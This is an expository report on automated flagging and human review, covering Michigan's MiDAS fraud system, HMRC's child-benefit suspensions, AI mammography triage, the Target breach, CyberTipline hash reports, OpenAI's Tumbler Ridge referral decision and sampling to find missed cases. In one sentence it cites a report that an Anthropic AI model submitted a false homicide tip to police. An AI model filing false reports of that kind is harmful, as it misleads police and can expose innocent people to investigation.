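Under the three-zone rule, a machine clears the cases with the lowest scores, acts on those with the highest, and leaves the rest to reviewers. Automatically clearing a case can go wrong in different ways from automatically acting against someone.

A wrong clearance lets something harmful through, and the harm falls on the organisation or on a victim who had no part in the decision. Often nobody notices, because a wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one. If someone does notice, they can reopen the case if the records still exist, but they can't undo what a thief or intruder did in the meantime.

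A person harmed by a wrong action has a strong reason to complain, which should expose the mistake. The organisation can often reverse it by unblocking a card or returning money. But while a cardholder learns about a blocked card within seconds, someone may learn about a fraud finding only when the state takes their tax refund.

### How MiDAS found people guilty of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had committed benefit fraud. According to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system could flag a claim, question the claimant, reach a finding and start collecting money, all without staff.

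MiDAS first compared people's benefits with the wages their employers had reported. Employers reported wages by quarter, so the agency asked them for a weekly breakdown. If an employer didn't provide one, the software divided the total equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would assign $500 to every week, including the eight without work. One claimant's file listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

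The system then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and offering eight possible reasons for believing they were entitled to the money. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim, received a fraud finding even if they denied giving false information. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

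Many people had little chance of seeing the questions. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so some questionnaires went to people whose benefits had already ended. Claimants got emails with instructions to check their online account but no mention of fraud. When letters came back undeliverable, the system kept sending mail to the same address.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system billed them for the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. It could then seize their tax refunds, and the agency could take money from their wages.

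Under Michigan law, fraud has to be intentional, and MiDAS had no way to assess intent. A claimant who didn't reply might have been lying, but might also have moved house or ignored a vague email. Staff had been reluctant to make fraud findings, which they considered too punitive. That reluctance may have been protecting people, but a contractor had recommended automation partly to overcome it.

### What the agency found when it looked again

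The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

People often quote an error rate of 93% instead, as a University of Michigan explainer (2024) does. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

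In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. The judge in the federal case made a similar distinction. Averaged wages can be a reason to investigate an overpayment, but they aren't enough to find someone guilty of fraud.

The 85% and 44% reversal rates come from groups that weren't randomly assigned, so the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with. The difference therefore doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate. The agency's reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply. The US Department of Labor had reported that most of the intentional fraud findings it examined were automatic decisions of this kind, so the policy probably raised the computer's reversal rate regardless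 of who had actually cheated.

The size of the two groups is in dispute. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have been automatic, but 64% of the cases in its final review were computer-only. Staff could also decide cases using the same if-then rules as the computer, so their involvement didn't guarantee a separate judgment.

The 44% is a poor result in itself. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain it. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff, and 72% of those relied on averaged wages. An investigator who sees only the average can't tell which weeks the person worked. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers were often slow to do so, so some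 of these claimants may really have been working.

#### Why appeals caught so little

According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, claimants accused of fraud could ask the agency to reconsider, go before an administrative judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a commission and then go to court. But appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of fraud findings, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the rest. The four claimants in that ruling suffered financial losses months or years after the finding, when the state seized tax refunds, took wages or refused new benefits.

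Even a prompt appeal could fail to stop the collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes a man the agency billed $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. The court ruled that claimants like him could seek damages from the state. A $20 million settlement followed, after people had waited nearly nine years.

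### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Mistakes are noticed sooner when they cause immediate harm. In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, began a large-scale search for parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The Home Office compared benefit records with airline data and identified people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC stopped their payments and then asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. By October, it had done this to 23,794 claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

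The airline data recorded plans to travel, which people sometimes cancel. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out but returned by ferry or train, or flew from Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reported that one mother lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York.

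| Outcome by April 2026 | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Payments restored after a check of tax records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed as ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

HMRC had therefore reinstated 14,156 people, or 59%. Its earlier estimate of wrong suspensions was 71%, and the current one could change too. Claimants in a 2024 pilot later appealed and overturned about 14% of the decisions against them. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that another 5,600 people hadn't responded to HMRC, which took this to mean that they had left the country. A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because someone who has just lost a regular payment has a strong reason to respond. But HMRC still can't tell from this alone whether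 someone emigrated or struggled with the form, which had 73 questions for many claimants.

The pilot had been more accurate, with 54% of investigated cases turning out to be ineligible. HMRC thinks the later figure was lower because it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. But in the pilot, experienced staff had also checked tax records for signs of a UK job before stopping any payments. HMRC dropped this step from the main rollout because those staff weren't available and their temporary replacements lacked the experience to do it.

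Restoring the check at the start would have spared the 5,327 people it later cleared. But HMRC would still have suspended the other 8,829 eligible claimants, who made up nearly half of the remaining cases. Asking people for evidence before stopping their money would have protected many more of them.

Rising calls from the affected parents alerted HMRC to a problem in mid-October. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not increase, so anyone watching only that number would have missed it. HMRC changed the process within weeks, whereas MiDAS had run for almost two years. By the end of December, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries into claimants it found eligible.

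The warning still came too late for many parents. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. An organisation that starts taking automatic action should go slowly enough to hear from the first people affected before it acts against the next group.

The second rollout, which began in March 2026, was much more cautious. HMRC started with 50 cases a week, checked tax records first, and gave people at least a month to respond before suspending anything. A match that is right 38% of the time can justify sending a letter, but it is a poor reason to stop a family's income. HMRC put the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, or roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim, so the savings from one such claim would cover the cost of many letters.

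### Closing cases as harmless

Automatic clearance is much more common than automatic action. In the worked example, the machine cleared 989,911 of the million items without human review, and only 10 of those it cleared were bad. No organisation could afford to have people read them all, so every flagging pipeline depends on automatic clearance to some extent.

Some teams let software close cases after flagging them. Microsoft's phishing agent closes the reports it judges harmless. Michigan's unemployment agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and early December 2022 and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in its MiDAS computer system, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. A closure rate measures how fast a queue shrinks, not whether the decisions were right.

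Checks on cleared cases tend to find only certain kinds of mistake. The alert filter that kept all 592 known attacks might still have discarded unknown ones, and in the card-fraud system, customers do the checking by disputing payments. The Microsoft trial tested this more directly because analysts also judged the emails that the agent would have closed, and caught just over half of the malicious ones.

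Leaving the checking to customers works fairly well for stolen card numbers, because the cardholder can see the payment on a statement, but it doesn't work for an intruder who quietly copies files. A bank can therefore be more confident about clearing low-scoring payments than a security team can be about closing low-scoring alerts, even if their machines have the same recall.

### The Swedish mammography trial

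The strongest randomised evidence that machine triage can reduce human reading comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this process or one supported by AI.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also helped radiologists read the scans, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so the trial can't separate the benefit of this help from the benefit of the triage.

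Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard process. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports earlier results showing that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% both with and without AI.

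Sending every scan to one radiologist instead of two would have cut the workload by 50%. The trial cut it by 44%, so roughly one scan in eight still had a second reader. Because a person read every scan, the trial shows that a machine can decide which scans need a second reader, but not that it can clear scans alone.

Norwegian data suggest that a machine might also be able to clear some scans alone. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its lowest score to about 24% of the cancer-free scans and to 26 of 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had found 3 of those 26 at screening, and the other 23 were diagnosed later. If nobody had read the lowest-scoring scans, radiologists would have had about a quarter less to read and would have missed 3 of the 949 cancers they found. But this is a calculation from old scans, and a trial might reveal problems that the calculation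 can't.

#### Why it worked there

The score was useful because it put most cancers in a small group of scans. In the Norwegian sample, 80% of the cancers had a score of 10. Mammograms are also fairly standardised, and tumours don't adapt to avoid detection. If the machine wrongly flags a scan, the woman has further tests and perhaps a frightening wait, but nobody accuses her of anything.

Researchers in the trial could also compare how many cancers each process had missed, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and doctors then diagnose them, whatever the machine's score was.

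Even under these conditions, thresholds need maintenance. Norwegian researchers compared two versions of an AI model and found that the older one gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A rule that sends every case scored 10 to two readers would therefore work differently after an update. In a British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system ran at 12 screening sites without affecting patients' care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be reset.

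Forensic settings lack most of these advantages. An intrusion may never be discovered, fraudsters can learn what a bank's system flags and stay below the threshold, and deepfake detectors that do well on familiar material can fail on a shaky phone video. The Swedish trial also had a second reading to save, while many security alerts are never read at all. A team with one analyst per alert would save no time by copying the trial's design, because it has no second reading to cut. To save time, it would have to remove its only reader.

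### Nominal review

After the MiDAS failure, the Michigan agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. Having a person approve each decision is worth little as a remedy, though, if that person doesn't have the time, information or authority to disagree. This is called nominal review, because the person signs a decision that the machine has in effect made.

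HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made the decision to suspend each claimant's payments. They followed guidance and could take some circumstances into account, such as a request for more time. But the process was to stop payments as soon as an enquiry began, before the claimant had responded and without the tax records that would have cleared thousands of people. In most cases, the airline match had probably determined the outcome before anyone at HMRC looked at the case.

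It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a person or a machine decided a case. In Michigan, an employee entered a man's old questionnaire answers and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, the computer moved the cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". One employee swore that she had decided the cases herself, and another testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision, which the judge called remarkable. This uncertainty can make it harder for people to get redress. The District Court refused to let claimants sue as a group partly because the amount of human involvement varied.

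Lack of time is the easiest problem to spot. An organisation can divide reviewers' hours by the number of cases and compare the result with how long a proper check takes. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, analysts would have had 2 to 11 seconds per alert, so requiring a signature on each one would have been pointless.

A reviewer needs evidence the machine didn't use, such as a weekly payslip or a conversation with the claimant. More time with the same evidence doesn't help. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases, and hearings often brought out facts the agency hadn't had. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure isn't the error rate for all the agency's decisions.

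Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the machine without being punished for it. If overruling it takes a written justification and a manager's approval, while agreeing takes one click, a busy reviewer will tend to agree.

Managers sometimes judge whether review is real by how often reviewers overrule the machine, but a low rate can mean either that reviewers miss its errors or that it makes few. An independent check of a random sample of decisions can distinguish the two. If reviewers overrule 1% of the machine's decisions and the check finds that 40% were wrong, the review is nominal. If the check also finds about 1%, and reviewers are overruling the right cases, the machine is good at the task. The organisation can then ask whether catching that 1% is worth the reviewers' time, or whether the machine could decide alone, with a person available to anyone who wants to challenge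 the result.

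## What is lost when a case changes hands?

A reviewer who recognises a bad case often can't deal with it alone. A security analyst may need the team that runs the servers, and a platform that finds a threat of violence may need the police. Whoever receives the case starts with only what the sender passes on. In the worked example, reviewers recognised about 65 of the 100 bad items. If one in ten of those led to no action after the handoff, the organisation would act on only about 58.

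Handoffs can fail in at least five ways:

- The alert arrives without its evidence, so the receiver has to guess or repeat the investigation.
- A probability becomes a verdict, as when "probably fake" turns into "fake".
- Nobody owns the case, because everyone who knows about it expects someone else to act.
- The receiver assumes that someone has already checked.
- The rule for referring cases doesn't fit this one, so it never leaves the first organisation.

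### Target's unanswered alerts

In the 2013 theft of card data from Target, a team in Bangalore passed an alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the attackers had infected most of Target's tills with software that copied card details by 30 November. That day they also installed malware on a company server to send the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's detection system, made by the security company FireEye, reportedly raised an urgent alert at each installation.

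The alert conveyed only part of the evidence. FireEye's software had decoded the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data, and another company's antivirus software had detected malicious behaviour on the same Target server around 28 November. But the alert Target's security staff received had the generic name "malware.binary". The committee's staff suggest that the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often.

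The attackers began sending data out on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first alerts to stop them. Target's executives testified that they didn't know about the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes a press report that investigators found FireEye's alerts in the logs only after that. By then the thieves had been collecting data for ten days, and they took details of about 40 million cards.

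Nobody has publicly established why the Minneapolis team did nothing. The committee's staff, who worked from press reports and expert analyses, don't name who read the alerts or who was responsible for responding. The team may have judged the alert harmless, left it unread, or expected someone else to handle it. A clearer alert would help in the first case, but making a named person responsible for responding would help more in the other two.

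### Files that nobody opened

The CyberTipline is the US system through which online platforms report suspected images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, receives the reports and forwards them to police. US law requires platforms to report such material when they become aware of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* states that the company, which makes ChatGPT, sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026.

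Platforms find many of these files by matching them against files already reviewed. An employee looks at an image once and classifies it, and software turns the file into a hash, a short string of characters that a different file is very unlikely to produce. When someone later uploads a file with the same hash, the software can report it without anyone looking again. This is fast and spares staff from seeing the same abuse repeatedly.

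A file flagged by software can reach the police before anyone has opened it. In June 2015, Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account and automatically sent a report to NCMEC. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), nobody at Google had opened the attachments, and someone at NCMEC forwarded them to a San Diego police task force without opening them either. An officer there viewed them without a warrant, then described them in detail when applying for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home.

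The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has searched something, police can repeat that search without a warrant but can't go further. Inside Privacy (2021) explains that the officer went further because no one at Google had looked at these images. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western US, therefore ruled the search unlawful and vacated Wilson's conviction.

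The trial court had taken the opposite view. *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the court found a "virtual certainty" that the files were identical to ones a Google employee had already identified. That is a reasonable argument about matching in general, since good hashes almost never confuse two files. But the opinion in *United States v. Wilson* notes that nothing in the record described exactly how Google assigned its hashes. Even a perfect match would only show that the file was the same as an earlier one, not that the employee had classified the earlier one correctly.

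US appeals courts disagree on this question, so the effect of leaving a file unopened depends partly on where the police are. Where the Wilson ruling applies, officers generally need a warrant to view the file, and must apply for it without knowing exactly what the file shows.

This makes it important for a report to state whether anyone viewed the file. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed people at platforms, NCMEC and police forces. They found that the reporting form has a box for this information, but platforms don't always fill it in. If a platform doesn't confirm that someone viewed the file, NCMEC's staff can't open it to judge its urgency before passing it on.

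The officers in the Stanford study had more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which ones mattered most. A report that leads to a child in danger can look like one that leads nowhere. Some reports concern memes that people shared as a bad joke or out of outrage. Many also lacked basic details about the user or the offence, which the researchers said was partly because platforms put too little engineering work into their reporting.

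Having a person view every match before a platform reports it would remove most of the legal difficulty, but at half a minute per file, 126,597 files would take more than 1,000 hours, and the work is distressing. It seems better to have staff view the files in reports that suggest a child is in danger now, and to make the software fill in the "viewed" box correctly every time. Police also can't assume that every tip they receive comes from a person, as Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) illustrates.

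### Detector scores in the newsroom

Journalists who receive a suspicious clip often have little information about it besides a detector's score. If only 5% of the clips sent to a newsroom are fake, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine clips will flag about two genuine clips for every fake. The chance that a flagged clip is fake is therefore about one in three, but a journalist who hears only that a 90% accurate detector flagged it would probably put the chance much higher.

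The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with specialists in media forensics. WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, described some of its audio cases in a 2023 TED talk, *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?* In one, from Sudan, specialists used a model trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech and concluded, with almost no doubt, that the recording was authentic. In another, from West Africa, they couldn't reach a definite conclusion because the audio came from Twitter and had background noise.

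The third case concerned leaked recordings of the Indian politician Palanivel Thiagarajan, who said that AI had fabricated them. The specialists used almost an hour of his real speech to build a model of his voice, and Gregory summarised their conclusion as "at least partially real". Rest of World, the news site that had brought the case to WITNESS, reported in more detail that the analysts considered the second of the two clips authentic but couldn't determine whether the first was.

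"At least partially real" is accurate, but a headline writer could easily shorten it to "real", and the politician's supporters to "partly fake". It would be safer to keep a separate finding for each clip and give the reason for any doubt. A journalist who reads "inconclusive because of background noise" can look for a cleaner copy, but wouldn't know to do that from a score of 50%. Giving the reason also makes it harder to present an inconclusive result as evidence of a fake.

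Few newsrooms can wait for several specialists to build a voice model before every story, so most clips will get a quick score or no check at all. Whoever passes on a score can still say which copy they tested and whether the detector is known to work on that kind of material.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six victims were at a school, and the other two were her mother and half-brother. OpenAI had by then known about her ChatGPT account for eight months.

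O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main steps in writing to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it, because it hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning". After police released the shooter's name, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

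Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities and eventually decided not to. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities.

According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part and says the executive the plaintiffs blame wasn't involved.

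No court has decided which account is right, and the public hasn't seen the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A California judge has since ordered their release (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The conversations should show how close the case came to the threshold, though not who made the decision.

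#### The referral rule

By OpenAI's own account, the automated flag worked and a person reviewed it, but the case did not meet the rule for referral. O'Leary described the revised criteria as more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with a chatbot. Someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell ChatGPT the date, so a reviewer who waits for such details will miss some real plans, however carefully they read.

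The ban closed one account but didn't make its owner less dangerous, and she continued her conversations with ChatGPT on a second account without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI had closed its case without a referral, so no one outside the company could take over.

There is a serious argument for a high threshold for referring users to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the victims, reports that OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger, and a mistaken referral exposes private conversations to the police. One terrible miss doesn't prove that the rule was wrong overall. Judging that would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without referring them, and how many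 of those users went on to hurt anyone.

Osman (2026) reported in March that Canada's AI minister wanted OpenAI to do something close to this by re-examining every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsidering whether to send it to the RCMP. Altman reportedly replied that reassessments were already under way. Such a review could find people who are still dangerous and would show how many more referrals the looser rule produces.

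O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. The company had loosened its criteria "several months" before the letter, but Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company hadn't answered questions about exactly when. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that companies shouldn't set their own reporting thresholds and called for a national minimum. A shared minimum would at least let outsiders compare companies, but it would only help if it covered users who don't spell out their plans.

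#### Reaching the right police force

Deciding to refer a case is of little use if the company doesn't know whom to call. The premier's office said in a statement that OpenAI staff met a British Columbia official the day after the shooting, at a meeting already scheduled to discuss a Canadian office, and asked for a contact at the RCMP the next day. The office added that OpenAI hadn't told anyone in government that it might have evidence about the shooting. The Post Millennial quotes the statement from the Globe and Mail.

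The request suggests that OpenAI had no established route to the RCMP, so a referral in June 2025 might have met the same obstacle. O'Leary has since promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. NCMEC gives every platform a single place to report child abuse images. There is no equivalent for threats of violence, so each company has to find the right police force in each country.

#### After the rule changed

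OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flagged cases as of April. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, including earlier behaviour. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, sometimes with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

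OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). So it's unclear from this number whether the new rule catches more real threats or mainly sends the police more false positives. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing these figures.

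A referral in Brazil shows how much can depend on what the sender includes. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, says state police arrested the farmer on 19 June, three days after receiving the case from the ministry. They believed he planned to act by 20 June. A police official said that everything OpenAI had reported proved correct when officers arrived, and that they found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances.

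The farmer denies intending to harm his son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag, and prosecutors hadn't charged him when the BBC published its report. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police couldn't tell whether he had raised the most alarming ideas himself or was answering the chatbot's questions. The referral may still have saved a child's life. Including the replies would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, and the police could have acted just as quickly, with better evidence for deciding what to do next.

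### What makes handoffs safer

Some of the best evidence on remedies comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every shift change. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of a method called I-PASS at nine hospitals. The doctor going off duty states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The doctor coming on duty then repeats the main points back.

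Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a separate control group, so other improvements may have contributed. The programme also included training and feedback, so a new form alone might achieve less.

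The same structure could have put the scattered evidence at Target in one place:

| Part of the handoff | What Target's note could have contained |
|---|---|
| Severity | Urgent: malware for sending stolen data out of the network |
| Summary | Found on a company server on 30 November; other antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November |
| Actions | Disconnect the server and block the outside addresses that FireEye had decoded |
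| What might happen next | The attackers update the malware or start sending data |
| Receiver's reply | Who is responsible, what they will do first, and by when |

The last row requires more than a confirmation of receipt, because confirmation may do little. Hardeep Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, followed 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans. Doctors failed to acknowledge 18% of them. Acknowledging an alert evidently didn't mean that anyone had made a plan, since patients went without timely follow-up about as often when a doctor had acknowledged the alert (7.3%) as when nobody had (9.7%), a difference that could be due to chance.

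Their results also support naming one owner. When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that the patient would lack timely follow-up roughly doubled. Each clinician may have assumed the other would follow up. The researchers didn't assign alerts at random, so the cases that went to two people may have been more complicated. When the radiologist also spoke to someone, the odds of a lapse were about 88% lower, which makes a phone call look worthwhile for the most serious cases.

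A security team can copy in as many people as it likes, provided that one of them knows the case is theirs. When a case moves between organisations, the sender should keep it until a named person at the receiving organisation accepts it. OpenAI's new police contacts could make that possible if they are people who can take responsibility for a case, rather than a shared inbox.

There is less direct evidence for time limits. They probably help only if missing one has an effect, such as automatically moving the case to a second person. With a one-hour limit like that, Target's first alert would have reached someone else on 30 November, before any data had left. The right limit depends on how fast the harm can happen. The Brazilian police thought they had four days from the ministry's message to the planned killing, so a weekly review of new referrals could have come too late.

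The sender also needs a minimum period for keeping the evidence. US platforms once had to preserve the material behind a CyberTipline report for only 90 days, and an overloaded police force could easily take longer than that to open the case. Congress extended the period to a year in 2024.

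## How can misses be found?

When the machine never flags a bad item, or a reviewer clears it, the pipeline's records look the same as they would for a harmless item. These misses differ from cases lost in a handoff, which someone had already recognised. To find misses, an organisation has to look outside its normal queue.

### Why the records hide misses

Reviewers investigate only flagged items, so only those items get labels from an investigation. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, policing, financial auditing and content moderation. A closely related problem, verification bias, has long been known in medicine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as the error that arises when only some patients, chosen by their doctors, get the definitive test.

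Suppose 100 bad items enter a pipeline, 60 of a familiar kind and 40 of a new kind. The machine flags 54 of the familiar ones and 4 of the new ones, and reviewers recognise all 58 as bad. The organisation knows of no other bad items, so the machine's recall appears to be 100% when it is really 58%.

Retraining can make this worse. If the organisation treats unflagged items as harmless, 36 of the 40 bad items of the new kind will be labelled harmless in its training data. A machine trained on those labels will tend to classify the new kind as harmless, and may flag even fewer next time.

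How long a miss stays hidden depends on whether anyone else notices it. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that in fraud detection, the truth eventually emerges about payments the system lets through, but nobody verifies the ones it blocks. That is roughly right for stolen cards, because the cardholder can complain, but money laundering has no cardholder to do so. *AMLgentex* (2025), a tool for generating artificial bank data, allows for most transactions being unlabelled and some labels being wrong. Labels can be wrong because investigators may report a harmless payment out of caution or close a criminal case by mistake.

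*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tests laundering detectors on simulated payments in which only 14.5% of the criminal ones ever get a confirmed label. Evasive schemes are labelled about half as often as standard ones. The proportions may differ in real data, but any bank that ranks detectors by labels like these will tend to favour those that best catch the less evasive schemes.

### Random samples of unflagged items

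The most direct way to find misses is to pick unflagged items at random and investigate them as thoroughly as flagged ones. If a share p of the unflagged items is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains no bad items is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a sample of n contains no bad items, the share of bad items among all the unflagged ones is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

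If a sample of 3,000 unflagged items contains no bad ones, up to 0.1% of all unflagged items could still be bad, or 1,000 in a million. That is a weak guarantee when bad items are rare. In the worked example with a million items, the machine left 989,911 unflagged, 10 of them bad. A reviewer checking 12 items an hour would need 250 hours to check 3,000 of these, and there is a 97% chance that the sample would include none of the ten. After a clean sample, the organisation would know about the 90 bad items the machine flagged, but only that the machine had missed fewer than about 990 others, so its recall could be as low as 8%.

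Finding one bad item in the sample would also leave the total number of misses uncertain. The estimate would be about 330, with a 95% range from about 8 to 1,800. Even if the machine had missed nothing, ruling out ten or more misses would require checking about 256,000 items.

Random samples are more useful at later stages of the pipeline, where bad items make up a larger share of what each stage discards:

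| Stage | Items discarded | Bad items among them | Bad items in a random 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 989,911 | 10 | 0.03 on average |
| Second filter | about 9,900 | 18 | about 5 on average |
| Reviewer | about 107 | 7 | Small enough to recheck everything |

An organisation with 250 hours for auditing would learn much more from the filter's discards than from the machine's. A second person would need about nine hours to reread everything the reviewer cleared. Sampling would also work well for the phishing agent that Microsoft tested. In that trial, one in 20 of the emails it called harmless was malicious, so a sample of 200 of them would contain about ten malicious emails.

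The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item in the sample, but auditors can miss rare targets too. If they miss 30% of them, the upper limit from a clean sample of 3,000 rises from 0.1% to 0.14%. A bigger sample won't reveal bad items that look harmless on all the evidence the organisation collects.

#### Sampling near the threshold

If the machine's score is any good, many of its misses will have scores just below the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed items are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged items. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged items has a 3% chance of including any of the ten. Randomly sampling 2,000 items from the top 10,000 and 1,000 from the rest raises that chance to 83%.

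To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor has to weight each bad item by how many items it represents. A bad item from the top group counts as five, because the auditor checked one in five items there, and one from the rest counts as about 980.

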